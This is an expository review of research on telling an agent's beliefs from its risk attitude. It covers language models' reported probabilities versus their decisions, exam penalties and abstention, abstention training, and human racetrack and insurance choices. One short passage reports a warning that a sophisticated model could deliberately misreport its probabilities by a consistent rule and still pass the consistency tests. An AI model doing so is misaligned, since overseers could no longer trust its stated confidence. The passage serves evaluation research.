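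The rejection in all 16 combinations is also less reliable than it looks, because some of the mutual information estimates seem too high. For Llama 4 Scout on infant crying, the estimate was 0.42. A decision with that much information about the diagnosis should cut the squared error by at least 40%, but the forest's error fell by only 11%. One possible reason is that each patient appears five times with the same diagnosis. The estimator compares each answer with its nearest neighbours, which may be other answers about the same patient. The researchers kept all the answers about a patient together in the forest to avoid this problem, but they mention no such precaution for the mutual information. The safer count is probably the forest's, which shows a reliable failure in 8 of the 16 combinations.

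Poor calibration does not explain the failures. When Yamin and colleagues rescaled the reports to match the actual frequencies of illness, all 16 combinations still failed, and the estimated mutual information rose in 15 of them. The rise isn't surprising, because such rescaling can merge neighbouring reports into one value and lose the distinctions between them.

The models did better on monotonicity. The researchers sorted the reports into five groups from lowest to highest, found the best-fitting values of d, and took the smallest step between neighbouring groups whose choices differed. The step was reliably above zero in 9 combinations, which is a strict pass. In 6 others the interval included zero but no negative values, which is compatible with a weak pass, where the sum may stay level but does not fall. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever failed, and it did so narrowly, with a smallest step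 of −0.011 on a scale from −1 to 1. Results were weakest on diabetes, where no model achieved a strict pass.

These models date from 2025. Smolin and Wilder tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6, on kidney-disease screening, a social deduction game and predictions of social science experiments. In capable models, the decisions usually contained little information about the outcome beyond the inferred belief. For the best models, a single reported probability predicted the other answers over 90% as well as a belief inferred from all the remaining answers. So reported probabilities seem to have become more closely linked to decisions, at least in simple decisions about a yes-or-no event.

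### Asking again under a scoring rule

A belief should not depend on how a researcher asks for it, so Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the model's reported probability changed when they told it that they would score its answer by squared error. The table compares the typical difference between answers to the two prompts with the spread of repeated answers to the original prompt. Both are in percentage points and averaged over the four tasks.

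| Model | Spread of repeated answers | Difference between the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 11 | 11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 10 | 22 |

For the first three models, announcing the rule changed their reports no more than asking the same question twice did. Llama 4 Scout's reports moved by 22 points, so a researcher would have to decide which of its two numbers to treat as its belief.

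The stable reports are reassuring, but they don't show that the models respond to incentives, because the honest report is also the best one under squared error. An improper rule such as absolute error, under which a dishonest report can score better, would be more informative. Yamin and colleagues include a prompt announcing absolute error in their appendix, but they give results only for squared error.

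Another test checked whether the reports obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives a patient a 40% chance of an abnormal heart tracing, and a 60% chance of disease if the tracing is abnormal or 20% if it is normal. Before seeing the tracing, it should report a 36% chance of disease (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2). The models' reports usually broke this rule by much more than the predictions of a random forest trained on the true probabilities. Models that did well on the decision tests did not necessarily do well on this one.

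Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, found a related problem in diabetes diagnosis. They asked seven models for the probability of diabetes given a partial patient record, then asked again after revealing the remaining measurements. They compared each updated probability with the one that Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, produces from the model's own earlier answers. The typical gap ranged from about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For every model except GPT-4o, the updated probability predicted the diagnosis less well than the original one. These results don't count against the reported probabilities as explanations of the models' decisions, because an incoherent or inaccurate belief can still guide a decision.

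### Beliefs that change during the reasoning

Separate conversations prevent a model from matching its answers to each other. But a model that reasons before answering may reason differently in each conversation, so the probability it reports in one may differ from the probability it acts on in the other, even if it is honest in both.

Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the reported probabilities for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model was continuing.

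This could explain some of the failures of sufficiency in the medical tasks. If a model's reports vary by ten points from one conversation to the next, a single report is an imprecise measure of its usual belief about the patient, and its decision will contain some of the missing information. A researcher could average many reports on each patient before running the test, or copy one piece of reasoning into two new conversations and ask for the probability in one and the decision in the other. Smolin and Wilder used the second method on all 16 of their questions and found that answers based on the same reasoning generally predicted each other better, sometimes by a wide margin.

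### Passing both tests leaves the risk attitude unknown

If a model passes both tests, a researcher may reasonably treat its reported probabilities as its beliefs when explaining its decisions. Wilder, who worked on both studies, argues in a blog post that attributing beliefs to a system is productive if doing so helps us predict what it will do next.

But neither test depends on the numerical scale of the reports. The sufficiency test compares patients with the same report, and their reports would still match if the model doubled the odds in all of them. The monotonicity test uses only the order of the reports, which doubling the odds preserves. A model that inflates its reports this way, as some of the models offered coding contracts may have done, would still pass both tests.

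The tests therefore can't determine the model's risk attitude. A model might diagnose heart disease whenever it reports a probability above 20%. If it acts on that probability, it treats a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, but if it reports half the odds it acts on, it treats a missed case as only twice as bad. It passes the tests in both cases, because they accept any utility function that fits its reports and diagnoses.

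Yamin and colleagues also warn that the tests would not rule out deliberate misreporting by a sophisticated model. A model could seem less certain than it was by lowering all its reported probabilities by a consistent rule, and still pass. It would fail only if its misreporting removed information, for example by giving the same probability for patients it treated differently.

### Bets that contradict the stated probability

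A researcher can reject the reported probabilities more easily by assuming something about utility. Pal and colleagues told models what to maximize and compared the models' bets with their stated beliefs. For open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether a leading AI company would earn at least $100 billion in 2027, they recorded each model's probability, then showed it the market's probability and asked it to bet.

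Suppose a model reports a 60% chance that an event will happen, and a contract that pays $1 if it does costs 75 cents. By the model's report, that contract is worth 60 cents, so the model should bet against the event, paying 25 cents for a contract worth 40. If it wants the highest average profit, it should stake everything it has. If its utility is the logarithm of its money, it should stake (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25), or 20% of its money.

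With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than betting nothing would have been. A model might miscalculate how much to bet, so Pal and colleagues also looked at just which side it took. No model took the side its report implied more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models took the other side in most cases.

Risk aversion can't explain a bet on the wrong side. It could lead the model in the example to bet less against the event, or not bet at all, but not to buy the contract for 75 cents. Random error is also an unlikely explanation, because the models mostly chose the same sides whether the researchers asked them to maximize average profit or logarithmic utility. Most of the models had also bet correctly on artificial events such as a fair coin toss.

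The market price could explain some of the mismatches, since the models saw it only when they bet. A model that moved partway from its own 60% toward the market's 75% would still bet against the event. But a model that fully adopted the market's figure would expect no profit from either side, so its choice wouldn't reveal its earlier belief. The prompt may have encouraged models to adopt that figure by stressing that the market was fair. A model may also have ignored the price and bought the contract because it thought the event more likely than not.

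A researcher could check for the first of these by asking for the probability again, in a separate conversation that includes the price. If the second is right, the mistakes should occur mainly when the reported probability and the price are both above or both below 50%.

The strongest model in the experiment was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later models' bets may follow their beliefs more closely. Smolin and Wilder found that weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the prompt presented the same decision as a bet. An observer could mistake this for a general aversion to risk. The difference had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

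Pal and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles a monotonicity test. They told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether the models kept them. A model that acts on its confidence should defend an answer more often when it is more confident. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means that it always does so, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 over four sets of questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.44. When confidence was measured by the probabilities the model assigned to its answers, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89 on one set of factual questions, so it was more likely to abandon the answers it had seemed most sure of. When confidence was measured by how often the model repeated an answer, it scored 0.64 on the same questions, so whether it appeared to act against its confidence depended on how confidence was measured.

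### Asking a model for its reason

A developer could skip the probabilities and ask the model to explain its decision. If it had declined a treatment, for example, the explanation might be that success was unlikely or that failure would be too harmful. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested how far such explanations match what drives a choice.

Eight versions of small and medium-sized models chose from pairs of options with four attributes, each rated low, medium or high. In the medical task, the options were drugs that differed in efficacy, adherence, safety and durability. The model had to choose the drug that would most improve patients' health over five years and name the attribute that had mattered most.

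The researchers fitted an equation to 400 of these problems for each model and theme, and used another 100 to test it:

log odds of choosing A = β₀ + Σ β × (A's level − B's level)

Each of the four attributes in the sum has its own weight β. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and the drugs are otherwise equal, then efficacy adds 1.5 in favour of A and safety adds 2 in favour of B. With β₀ at zero, the equation predicts a choice of B, with safety as the main reason.

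The equation predicted 80.4% of the choices in the test problems, but the attribute the model named matched the equation's main reason only 61.0% of the time. The 61.0% figure makes the explanations look somewhat worse than they are, because it includes cases where the equation predicted the wrong drug. In those cases, the equation's main reason favours the drug it predicted, while the model will usually name an attribute that favours the drug it chose. If the two never match in those cases, they match in about 76% of the rest.

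Close calls also account for some of the disagreement. When Freedman and Toni based the main reason on the drug the model had actually chosen, the model named a different attribute 42.0% of the time in the quarter of cases where the two largest contributions were closest, and 11.0% of the time in the quarter where they were furthest apart. The models were not naming attributes at random, since when the researchers replaced durability with an irrelevant detail, such as the thickness of the label's border, the models named it in at most 0.3% of cases.

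In 314 cases where the two reasons differed, Freedman and Toni removed each attribute in turn and asked the model again. Its choice changed 59.2% of the time when they removed the attribute the equation had identified, and 36.0% of the time when they removed the one the model had named. The named attribute often had some influence, but the equation better predicted what the model would do.

These problems contain no probabilities, so they don't show how well a model can tell a low estimate of success from a strong dislike of failure. But they give a developer good reason to doubt an unsupported explanation that cites either one. If a model attributes its refusal to the consequences of failure, the developer can remove those consequences from the prompt and see whether it still refuses.

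## Exam questions with penalties: changing the stakes while the belief stays the same

Exam questions let a researcher change the penalty for a wrong answer without changing the task. If only the penalty rises, the model's belief that it can answer correctly should stay the same. Its decision threshold, the lowest probability of being correct at which it chooses to answer, should rise whatever its attitude to risk, as long as that attitude is fixed.

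Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points and "I don't know" earns nothing. If the probability of being right is p, answering earns on average:

p × 1 − (1−p) × k

The optimal policy is to answer only if this is at least zero, which means that p must be at least k/(1+k).

| Penalty for a wrong answer (k) | Lowest chance of being right at which answering pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
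| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

Most exams for language models have no penalty, so a guess never scores worse than a blank. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues proposed that exams state a confidence threshold for answering and set the penalty to match. For a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points if a right one earns 1. The best decision depends only on the ratio of these payoffs. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), a threshold of 85% means that a right answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85, so the best decisions are the same as if they earned 1 and lost 5.67.

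### What each explanation predicts

Suppose an agent acts on c times the true odds of being right and counts each lost point m times. It answers when:

log(p/(1−p)) ≥ log k + log m − log c

An overconfident agent has c above 1, and a risk-seeking agent may have m below 1. Either fault lowers the threshold by a fixed amount in log odds, but a higher penalty still raises the threshold. The table shows what share of an exam's questions different agents would answer if their true chances of being right were spread evenly from 0 to 100%.

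| Agent | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs, counts losses and gains equally | 100% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Overconfident, acts on four times the true odds | 100% | 80% | 50% | 31% |
| Risk seeking, counts a lost point as a quarter | 100% | 80% | 50% | 31% |
| Disregards the penalty, answers above a 20% chance | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Certain of every answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

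As with the refused bets, this design can't separate a wrong belief from a different weight on losses. But it can detect an agent whose rule for answering ignores the stakes. That agent looks just like the overconfident one when the penalty is 1, and differs from it only at other penalties.

An agent that is certain of every answer also produces a flat line, because no penalty can deter it. A researcher must therefore check the agent's confidence before concluding that it ignores the stakes. The same goes for an agent that abstains from every question, since it may believe all its answers are probably wrong.

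Risk seeking can also mean that large losses count for less than their size. An agent that counts a loss of k points as √k would need a 75% chance of being right to answer at a penalty of 9, and a 91% chance at a penalty of 100. Its line is less steep but not flat. The line would be flat only if a loss of 100 points counted about as much as a loss of 1, which is hard to distinguish from disregarding the penalty.

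### Ten models that went on answering

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran this test, which they call RiskEval, in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told ten models the scoring rule above and varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100, which moves the best threshold from 9% to 99%. The models either answered and stated a numerical confidence, or wrote "ABSTAIN". Unlike the models offered coding contracts, these models rated an answer they had just worked out.

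The researchers used all of GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), 128 questions from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from experts), and 128 from GSM8K (school arithmetic problems).

The models almost never abstained, even at the highest penalties. Their average reported confidence also barely changed, which supports the assumption that changing the penalty doesn't change the belief. The table shows results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. Scores are points per question divided by 1+k, so abstaining from every question scores 0 and a wrong answer scores close to −1.

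| Model | Average reported confidence | Decisions that were best given that confidence | Actual score | Score if it had followed its reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | 0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-Next, with reasoning | 94% | 49% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

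The last two columns help separate overconfidence from insensitivity to the penalty. GPT-5-nano would have lost almost nothing if it had acted on its reported confidence, so that confidence does not explain its losses. Qwen3-Next had both faults. It would still have lost heavily if it had acted on its reported confidence, which was much too high.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the probabilities a model reports may differ from those behind its decisions. But if beliefs alone explained why a model answers nearly every question at a penalty of 100, the probabilities behind its decisions would have to be at least 99% for almost every answer. That is hard to believe when the probabilities it reports average 51%.

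On GSM8K, by contrast, a flat line is often reasonable. Llama 4 Maverick reported 99.9% confidence there and was right about 98% of the time, and 99% of its decisions at high penalties were the best ones given its reported confidence. GPT-5-nano reported only 81% confidence, so it should nearly always have abstained if that figure was what it believed. It answered anyway and scored slightly better than it would have by following its reports. Its reports were too low, and it may have been acting on a higher and more accurate probability.

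The RiskEval prompt may have encouraged models to answer, because it told them to "provide your best answer" and did not tell them to maximize their score. A second version also told them to decide based on their confidence and abstain if it was too low, but this made almost no difference. Neither version stated the confidence threshold, so models had to work it out from the penalty.

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, did tell models to maximize the expected reward. They tested 11 models at penalties from 1 to 100. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model ever abstained, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the answers wrong. Abstention was also close to zero on GSM8K. But on GPQA, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no penalty to 21% at a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 2% to 11%. These two models responded to the stakes, but far too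 weakly, since at a penalty of 100 a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident.

One printed reply shows why such failures can be hard to interpret. DeepSeek-V3 noted that an arithmetic question was ambiguous and that a mistake would lose 5 points. It wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know", then answered $99,076.92. The researchers count this as wrong, but it is the correct total if both salaries in the question rose by 40%, which is a natural reading. The model may have answered because it had solved the problem. Errors in an answer key matter a great deal when penalties are high. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers 100 questions correctly but has one marked wrong scores −1.

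### Stating the threshold, and how to abstain

Models respond more when the prompt states the rule for abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues told models to choose an answer, silently rate their confidence from 0 to 100, and abstain if it fell below a stated threshold. They varied the threshold in steps of 10, and the models abstained more as it rose. GPT-4o was one of the models tested, so its weak response to penalties is not due to a fixed inability to use a threshold.

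GPT-4o still applied the threshold badly. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that it abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. Each question had four options, one of them correct, so even a blind guess had a 25% chance of being correct, and a calibrated model should never abstain at that threshold.

The prompt's wording also affects whether a model responds to the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues' original prompt had no reliable effect on Gemma 3 27B, so they generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. Gemma's abstention with that prompt shows that it can respond to a threshold, but not how it would respond to an ordinary request.

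Moon tested whether a rise in abstention comes from the threshold or from the wording, using 12 versions of four small open models and 500 factual questions. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", they abstained on 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although under the scoring rule abstention should rise with the threshold.

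The flat line at 91% could mean that the models thought nearly all their answers were more likely wrong than right. That can't be the whole explanation, because four other models' lines were also nearly flat, rising by at most 3.4 points, even though those models abstained on only 38% to 66% of the questions.

To take the model's own belief out of the decision, Moon also showed each model its earlier answer and stated the chance that it was correct. If the chance is 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. On a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two of the four model families gave their own estimate about as much weight as the stated one, so the test did not fully remove belief for them. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but on ordinary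 questions they still abstained only about 3 points more often as the threshold rose, so a model that can compare a given number with a threshold may not do the same with its own confidence.

Rewarding abstention has a stronger effect than penalizing mistakes. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) offered 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", which puts the threshold for answering at 70% confidence. They also asked the model for its confidence and gave it principles about honesty. GPT-5 mini then answered 56% of questions instead of 97%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. It abstained on 64% of the questions it would have got wrong but only 19% of those it would have got right. It still answered too often, because a calibrated model with a 70% threshold should be wrong at most 30% of the time when it answers.

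Reasoning alone does not seem to make models sensitive to penalties, since the reasoning models in RiskEval and in Mohamadi and colleagues' tests did no better than the others. Dividing the task into steps may help. Moon describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which models made better choices when they answered, estimated their confidence and calculated the expected score separately. Moon also describes a later test by Kalai and colleagues, in which four frontier models abstained more as the stated threshold rose. Yet at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four scored worse than a model that always abstains.

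RiskEval is therefore good evidence that many models don't work out a confidence threshold when given only a penalty, but it doesn't show that they can't use the stakes. Several models grew more cautious as the sums in a coin flip increased, when the prompt gave them the odds. In an exam, a model has to estimate its own chance of being right, derive the threshold and compare the two, and the model can fail at any of these steps.

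### Training models to abstain

The usual right-or-wrong training reward gives no penalty for wrong answers, so a model that always answers is doing what earned the most reward in training. Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on mathematics problems with different penalties. The copy trained without a penalty got 88% right and 11% wrong, and almost never abstained. The copy trained with a penalty of 10 got 63% right and 3% wrong, and abstained on 34%. With a 10-point penalty for each wrong answer, the first copy averages −0.26 points per question and the second averages 0.35.

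Each copy learned a level of caution suited to one penalty, rather than learning to adjust to the penalty stated in the prompt. When the researchers trained a single model on varying penalties and stated the penalty in each prompt, its abstention rate rose by only 8 points from the lowest penalty to the highest.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies one reason an earlier attempt to train a single model failed. A common training method has the model answer each question several times, subtracts the average reward for those answers from each reward, and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose half the answers are right and half are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1. With a penalty of 9, they are 1 and −9, but subtracting the average of −4 and dividing by the standard deviation of 5 turns them into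 1 and −1 again. The model learns from the same numbers in both cases, so the size of the penalty has no effect.

He and colleagues removed the division and reduced the largest penalties as training went on, so that these penalties wouldn't dominate training. They then told the model what share of its answers should be right. When this target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49% across eight sets of questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. This is strong evidence that one model can learn to use the stakes. But the division can't explain Mohamadi and colleagues' weak result, because their training method already left it out.

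The trained model could still be badly overconfident. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, its accuracy fell short of the target by 38 percentage points on average. Training a model to abstain more when the target is higher does not ensure that it can identify its wrong answers.

Moon's attempt at training shows that such a response can also be fragile. A model fine-tuned on thresholds of 50% and 90% answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold that it had not seen in training. After training on four thresholds, the model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should. But after either kind of training, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made the model answer about 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%, up from 5% or less.

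A developer can avoid this problem by applying the threshold outside the model, with a program that withholds any answer whose estimated probability of being correct is below the threshold. The program always responds to the stakes, but it can make poor decisions if the probabilities it receives are inaccurate. Moon fitted a correction to the models' probabilities on one set of factual questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, which includes many obscure facts. At a threshold of 75%, the program gave answers to 29% of the questions and scored worse than it would have by withholding every answer.

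## Racetrack bets and fitted choice models: separating the two from choices alone

There is a long record of racetrack bettors' choices, but nobody asks the bettors what probabilities they believe or tells them the true ones. The record shows that they overpay for longshots, the horses least likely to win. Snowberg and Wolfers (2010), in *Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias*, studied all 6.4 million starts in US horse races from 1992 to 2001. Betting on the favourite in every race would have lost 5.5% of the money staked. Bets at odds of 100/1 or longer, which pay at least $100 in profit per dollar if the horse wins, lost about 61%.

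A taste for risk explains these prices as well as a wrong probability does. Suppose a horse at 99/1 has a 0.4% chance of winning. A $1 bet returns $100 if the horse wins, so it returns 40 cents on average. A bettor who knows the true chance will pay $1 if having $100 is worth 250 times as much to her as having $1. A bettor who values money in proportion to its amount will also pay $1 if she treats the 0.4% chance as 1%.

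More data on simple win bets would not help separate the two explanations. Each has one number to adjust at every level of odds (the utility of the payoff in the first, the perceived probability in the second), so either can fit all the prices. Two earlier studies that tried to choose between them using only win bets reached opposite conclusions.

### Bets on the order of finish

Snowberg and Wolfers turned to more complicated bets, such as the exacta, a bet on which horse will finish first and which second. If an explanation is right, the utilities or perceived probabilities that fit the win bets should also predict exacta prices.

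Suppose two horses have odds of 4/1 and 9/1, adjusted for the track's share of the money. Bettors who value money in proportion to its amount must then be acting on winning chances of 1/5 and 1/10. Snowberg and Wolfers first assume that bettors treat the contest for second place as a new race among the remaining horses. If the 4/1 horse wins, the 9/1 horse's chance of coming second is 0.10/0.80, or 12.5%. The exacta for that order has a perceived chance of 0.20 × 0.125, or 2.5%, which corresponds to odds of 39/1. For the reverse order, the perceived chance is 0.10 × 0.20/0.90, or 2.2%, and the odds are 44/1.

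Risk-loving bettors with correct beliefs would accept worse odds. Snowberg and Wolfers found that a utility function with an Arrow–Pratt measure of −0.017 per unit bet fits the win bets reasonably well. That function implies that the horses' true chances of winning are 19.3% and 9.3%, and that the first exacta has a 2.2% chance. These bettors would price the exacta like a win bet on a horse with the same chance, at about 33/1, and would accept about 36/1 for the reverse order.

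The actual exactas averaged 39/1 and 44/1, as the misperception explanation predicts. On that explanation, bettors mainly misjudge very small chances, and this exacta combines two moderate ones. A taste for risk should raise the price of any bet at long odds, including one that combines moderate chances.

Snowberg and Wolfers made the same comparison for all the exactas in their data, and also for quinellas (bets on the first two horses in either order) and trifectas (bets on the first three in exact order). The error below is the average gap between the predicted and actual price, as a percentage of the actual price.

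| Bet | Number of bets | Error, taste for risk | Error, misperception | Misperception closer to the actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exacta | 197,551 | 34.3% | 28.0% | 57.9% |
| Quinella | 70,169 | 39.0% | 36.3% | 54.0% |
| Trifecta | 137,756 | 100% | 57.4% | 71.1% |

Misperception predicts all three better, though its errors are still large. The assumption about second place is not quite right, because a favourite that fails to win may have been injured and may finish well back. When Snowberg and Wolfers instead estimated the chances of coming second from actual results, misperception still predicted better, but on quinellas it was closer only 51.3% of the time.

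Another test gave a clearer result. The researchers used the exacta and quinella odds from 60,288 races to predict which of the top two horses had finished first. The misperception model's predictions rose with the actual results, with a slope of 0.63. The risk-love model's predictions had a slope of −0.59, so they tended to be wrong about which horse had won.

These results depend on how bettors think about an exacta. A bettor who misjudges probabilities might treat it as a single event with a 2.2% chance and price it like a horse with the same chance of winning, at about 33/1, just as the risk-loving bettor would. The evidence therefore favours the explanation that bettors distort the chance of each step and then multiply. Experiments also suggest that people often fail to combine the steps of a gamble into one probability. But the odds reflect all bettors together, so the test describes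 a hypothetical average bettor and cannot show that any particular person has a wrong belief.

### Insurance deductibles

Insurance records show what individual households chose. A deductible is the part of a claim that the household pays itself, and insurance with a lower deductible costs more. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (*The Nature of Risk Preferences*, 2013) studied the deductibles that 4,170 US households chose for car collision, other car damage and home insurance. They used more than a million yearly records for each type of insurance to estimate each household's chance of making a claim.

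They then assumed that a household acts on some probability Ω, which may differ from its estimated chance of a claim, and has an Arrow–Pratt measure r. It chooses the deductible d, with premium m, that has the highest value, apart from random error:

−(m + Ωd) − (r/2) × [(1−Ω)m² + Ω(m+d)²]

Suppose a household has a 5% chance of a claim and pays $200 for a policy with a $1,000 deductible. It would pay at most $50 more to lower the deductible to $500. The household may be risk neutral and act on a 10% chance of a claim, since 10% of $500 is $50, or it may act on the correct 5% and have an r of 0.00222. A further reduction to $250 separates these explanations, because the risk-neutral household would pay another $25 for it and the risk-averse household only $18.61. Risk aversion gives extra weight to large losses, so each dollar taken off the deductible is worth less to the risk-averse household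 once the deductible is smaller.

Barseghyan and colleagues found that households acted as if a 2% chance of a claim were 8%, a 5% chance were 11%, and a 10% chance were 16%. They estimated risk aversion, r, at 0.00064. When they assumed instead that households acted on the correct probabilities, the estimate rose to 0.0129, about twenty times as high. A model that leaves out distorted probabilities can therefore greatly overstate risk aversion.

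The estimated distortion changed little under other assumptions, but the estimate of r changed a great deal. It fell to about 0.00001 with another common form of utility function, became extremely small when the researchers halved the assumed random error, and rose to 0.002 when they assumed that every loss was only $750. These data are therefore much better evidence that households act on inflated probabilities than of how risk averse they are.

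Inflated probabilities could have several causes. A household may feel worse about a claim because it compares the result with having no claim. If Λ is the strength of this loss aversion and π is the weight the household gives to the probability of a claim, then:

Ω = π × [1 + Λ(1−π)]

With Λ equal to 1, the estimates imply that households weight a 5% chance at about 5.7%, which is nearly correct, but still weight a 2% chance at about 4.2%. Barseghyan and colleagues conclude that loss aversion alone cannot explain the pattern, though it may contribute.

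They also acknowledge that they cannot distinguish probability weighting from mistaken belief. A household that believes its chance of a claim is 11% and a household that knows it is 5% but gives it a weight of 11% will choose the same deductible from any menu. The difference matters to a government deciding whether to inform people about their risks, because accurate figures could help the first household but might not change the second's choice.

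*Inferring Risk Perceptions and Preferences using Choice from Insurance Menus* (Starc, Ericson and colleagues, 2016) shows how to separate perceived risk from risk preference without using claims records or assuming that people know their true risk. But if people also weight probabilities, a method that uses only their choices would presumably count the weighting as part of perceived risk. Telling some households their true chance of a claim before they choose would be more informative.

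### Fitting a choice model to language models' bets

*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* applies the same general method to five models from 2024 and 2025. In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, with six to nine in the majority colour. One box hides a coin. The player picks a colour and bets 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 95% of its points on it. The task lasts 64 rounds, and the score resets to 100 points every eight rounds.

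The language models almost always picked the majority colour, but the 120 people who played often did not when the split was close. People also bet more as the odds improved, while most of the models changed their bets much less.

The researchers fitted a formula with four parameters. If r is the share of red boxes, the probability of picking red is:

P(red) = c × r^α / [c × r^α + (1−c) × (1−r)^α]

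Here c is a bias toward red, with 0.5 meaning no bias, and α is probability distortion. With no bias and α equal to 1, P(red) is just the share of red boxes. A higher α makes likely events seem even more likely. If the player has S points and P is the probability given by the formula for its chosen colour, betting a share b has the value:

P × log[1 + S(1+b)] + (1−P) × log[1 + ρS(1−b)]

The researchers call ρ risk aversion. The player then chooses a bet by the softmax rule, and with a higher consistency γ it more reliably picks the bet with the highest value. The table shows the median estimates.

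| Player | Usual bet | Distortion (α) | Risk aversion (ρ) | Consistency (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Rises with the odds | 3.1 | 6.4 | 12.5 |
| GPT-4o | Below 50% | 5.0 | 513 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 60% | 4.9 | 0.36 | 6.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Below 30% | 4.8 | 693 | 7.2 |
| o4-mini | About 90% | 5.0 | 0.009 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 90% | 4.9 | 0.002 | 65.0 |

The researchers conclude that all five language models distort probabilities more than people do. They describe GPT-4o and Gemini as more risk averse than people and the other three as strongly risk seeking.

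### Why the estimates are hard to interpret

The estimates of distortion do not show that the models had wrong beliefs, because the formula uses P both for how often a player picks a colour and for how likely the player thinks that colour is to win. Suppose a player knows that six red boxes out of ten mean a 60% chance of red. Picking red every time is the best strategy, but under the formula a player with this correct belief picks red only 60% of the time.

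A player that always makes the best choice therefore gets a high estimate of α. If each split comes up equally often, the chance of picking the majority colour in all 64 rounds is about five in a billion when α is 1 and about 11% when α is 5. The language models' estimates are all just below 5, as they would be if the fitting program allowed nothing higher. When α is 5, the formula turns a 60% chance into 88%, even if the only unusual thing about the player is that it never picks the less likely colour.

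The label "risk seeking" is also misleading. A player that maximizes its expected score should bet 95% of its points every time, and o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came closest to this. They count as risk seeking because the logarithms in the formula already build in risk aversion. With ρ equal to 1 and a correct belief, a player with 100 points would bet only 25% of them when the chance of winning is 60%.

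At the other extreme, when ρS is large, increasing ρ further adds almost the same amount to the value of every bet, so it barely affects the choice between them. At a score of 100, the ρ estimates of 6.4 for people and 693 for Gemini have practically the same effect on choices.

The formula also seems to fit Gemini poorly. With Gemini's median estimates and a score of 100, the published equations predict an average bet of about 60% when six of the ten boxes are the majority colour, but Gemini usually bet less than 30%. If the researchers fitted the equations as published, their model cannot describe a player that always picks the likelier colour but bets little on it.

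Beliefs and preferences can also be confused in the study's model of the Iowa Gambling Task. The model multiplies each penalty by a loss weight, with a median of 1.87 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.59 for people. It has no term for the player's belief about how often penalties occur, so a player that remembered penalties as more frequent than they were would also get a higher loss weight.

### How the parameters trade off

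Even if we look only at the bets, distortion and risk aversion can each explain the same choices. For example, suppose two players have no colour bias and 100 points each. One has an α of 2.71 and a ρ of 1. The other has correct beliefs (α = 1) but a ρ of 0.02, so losses affect its choices much less.

| Share of boxes in the majority colour | Distorted player acts on | Its best bet | Accurate player acts on | Its best bet |
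|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| 70% | 91% | 75% | 70% | 75% |
| 80% | 98% | 95% | 80% | 95% |
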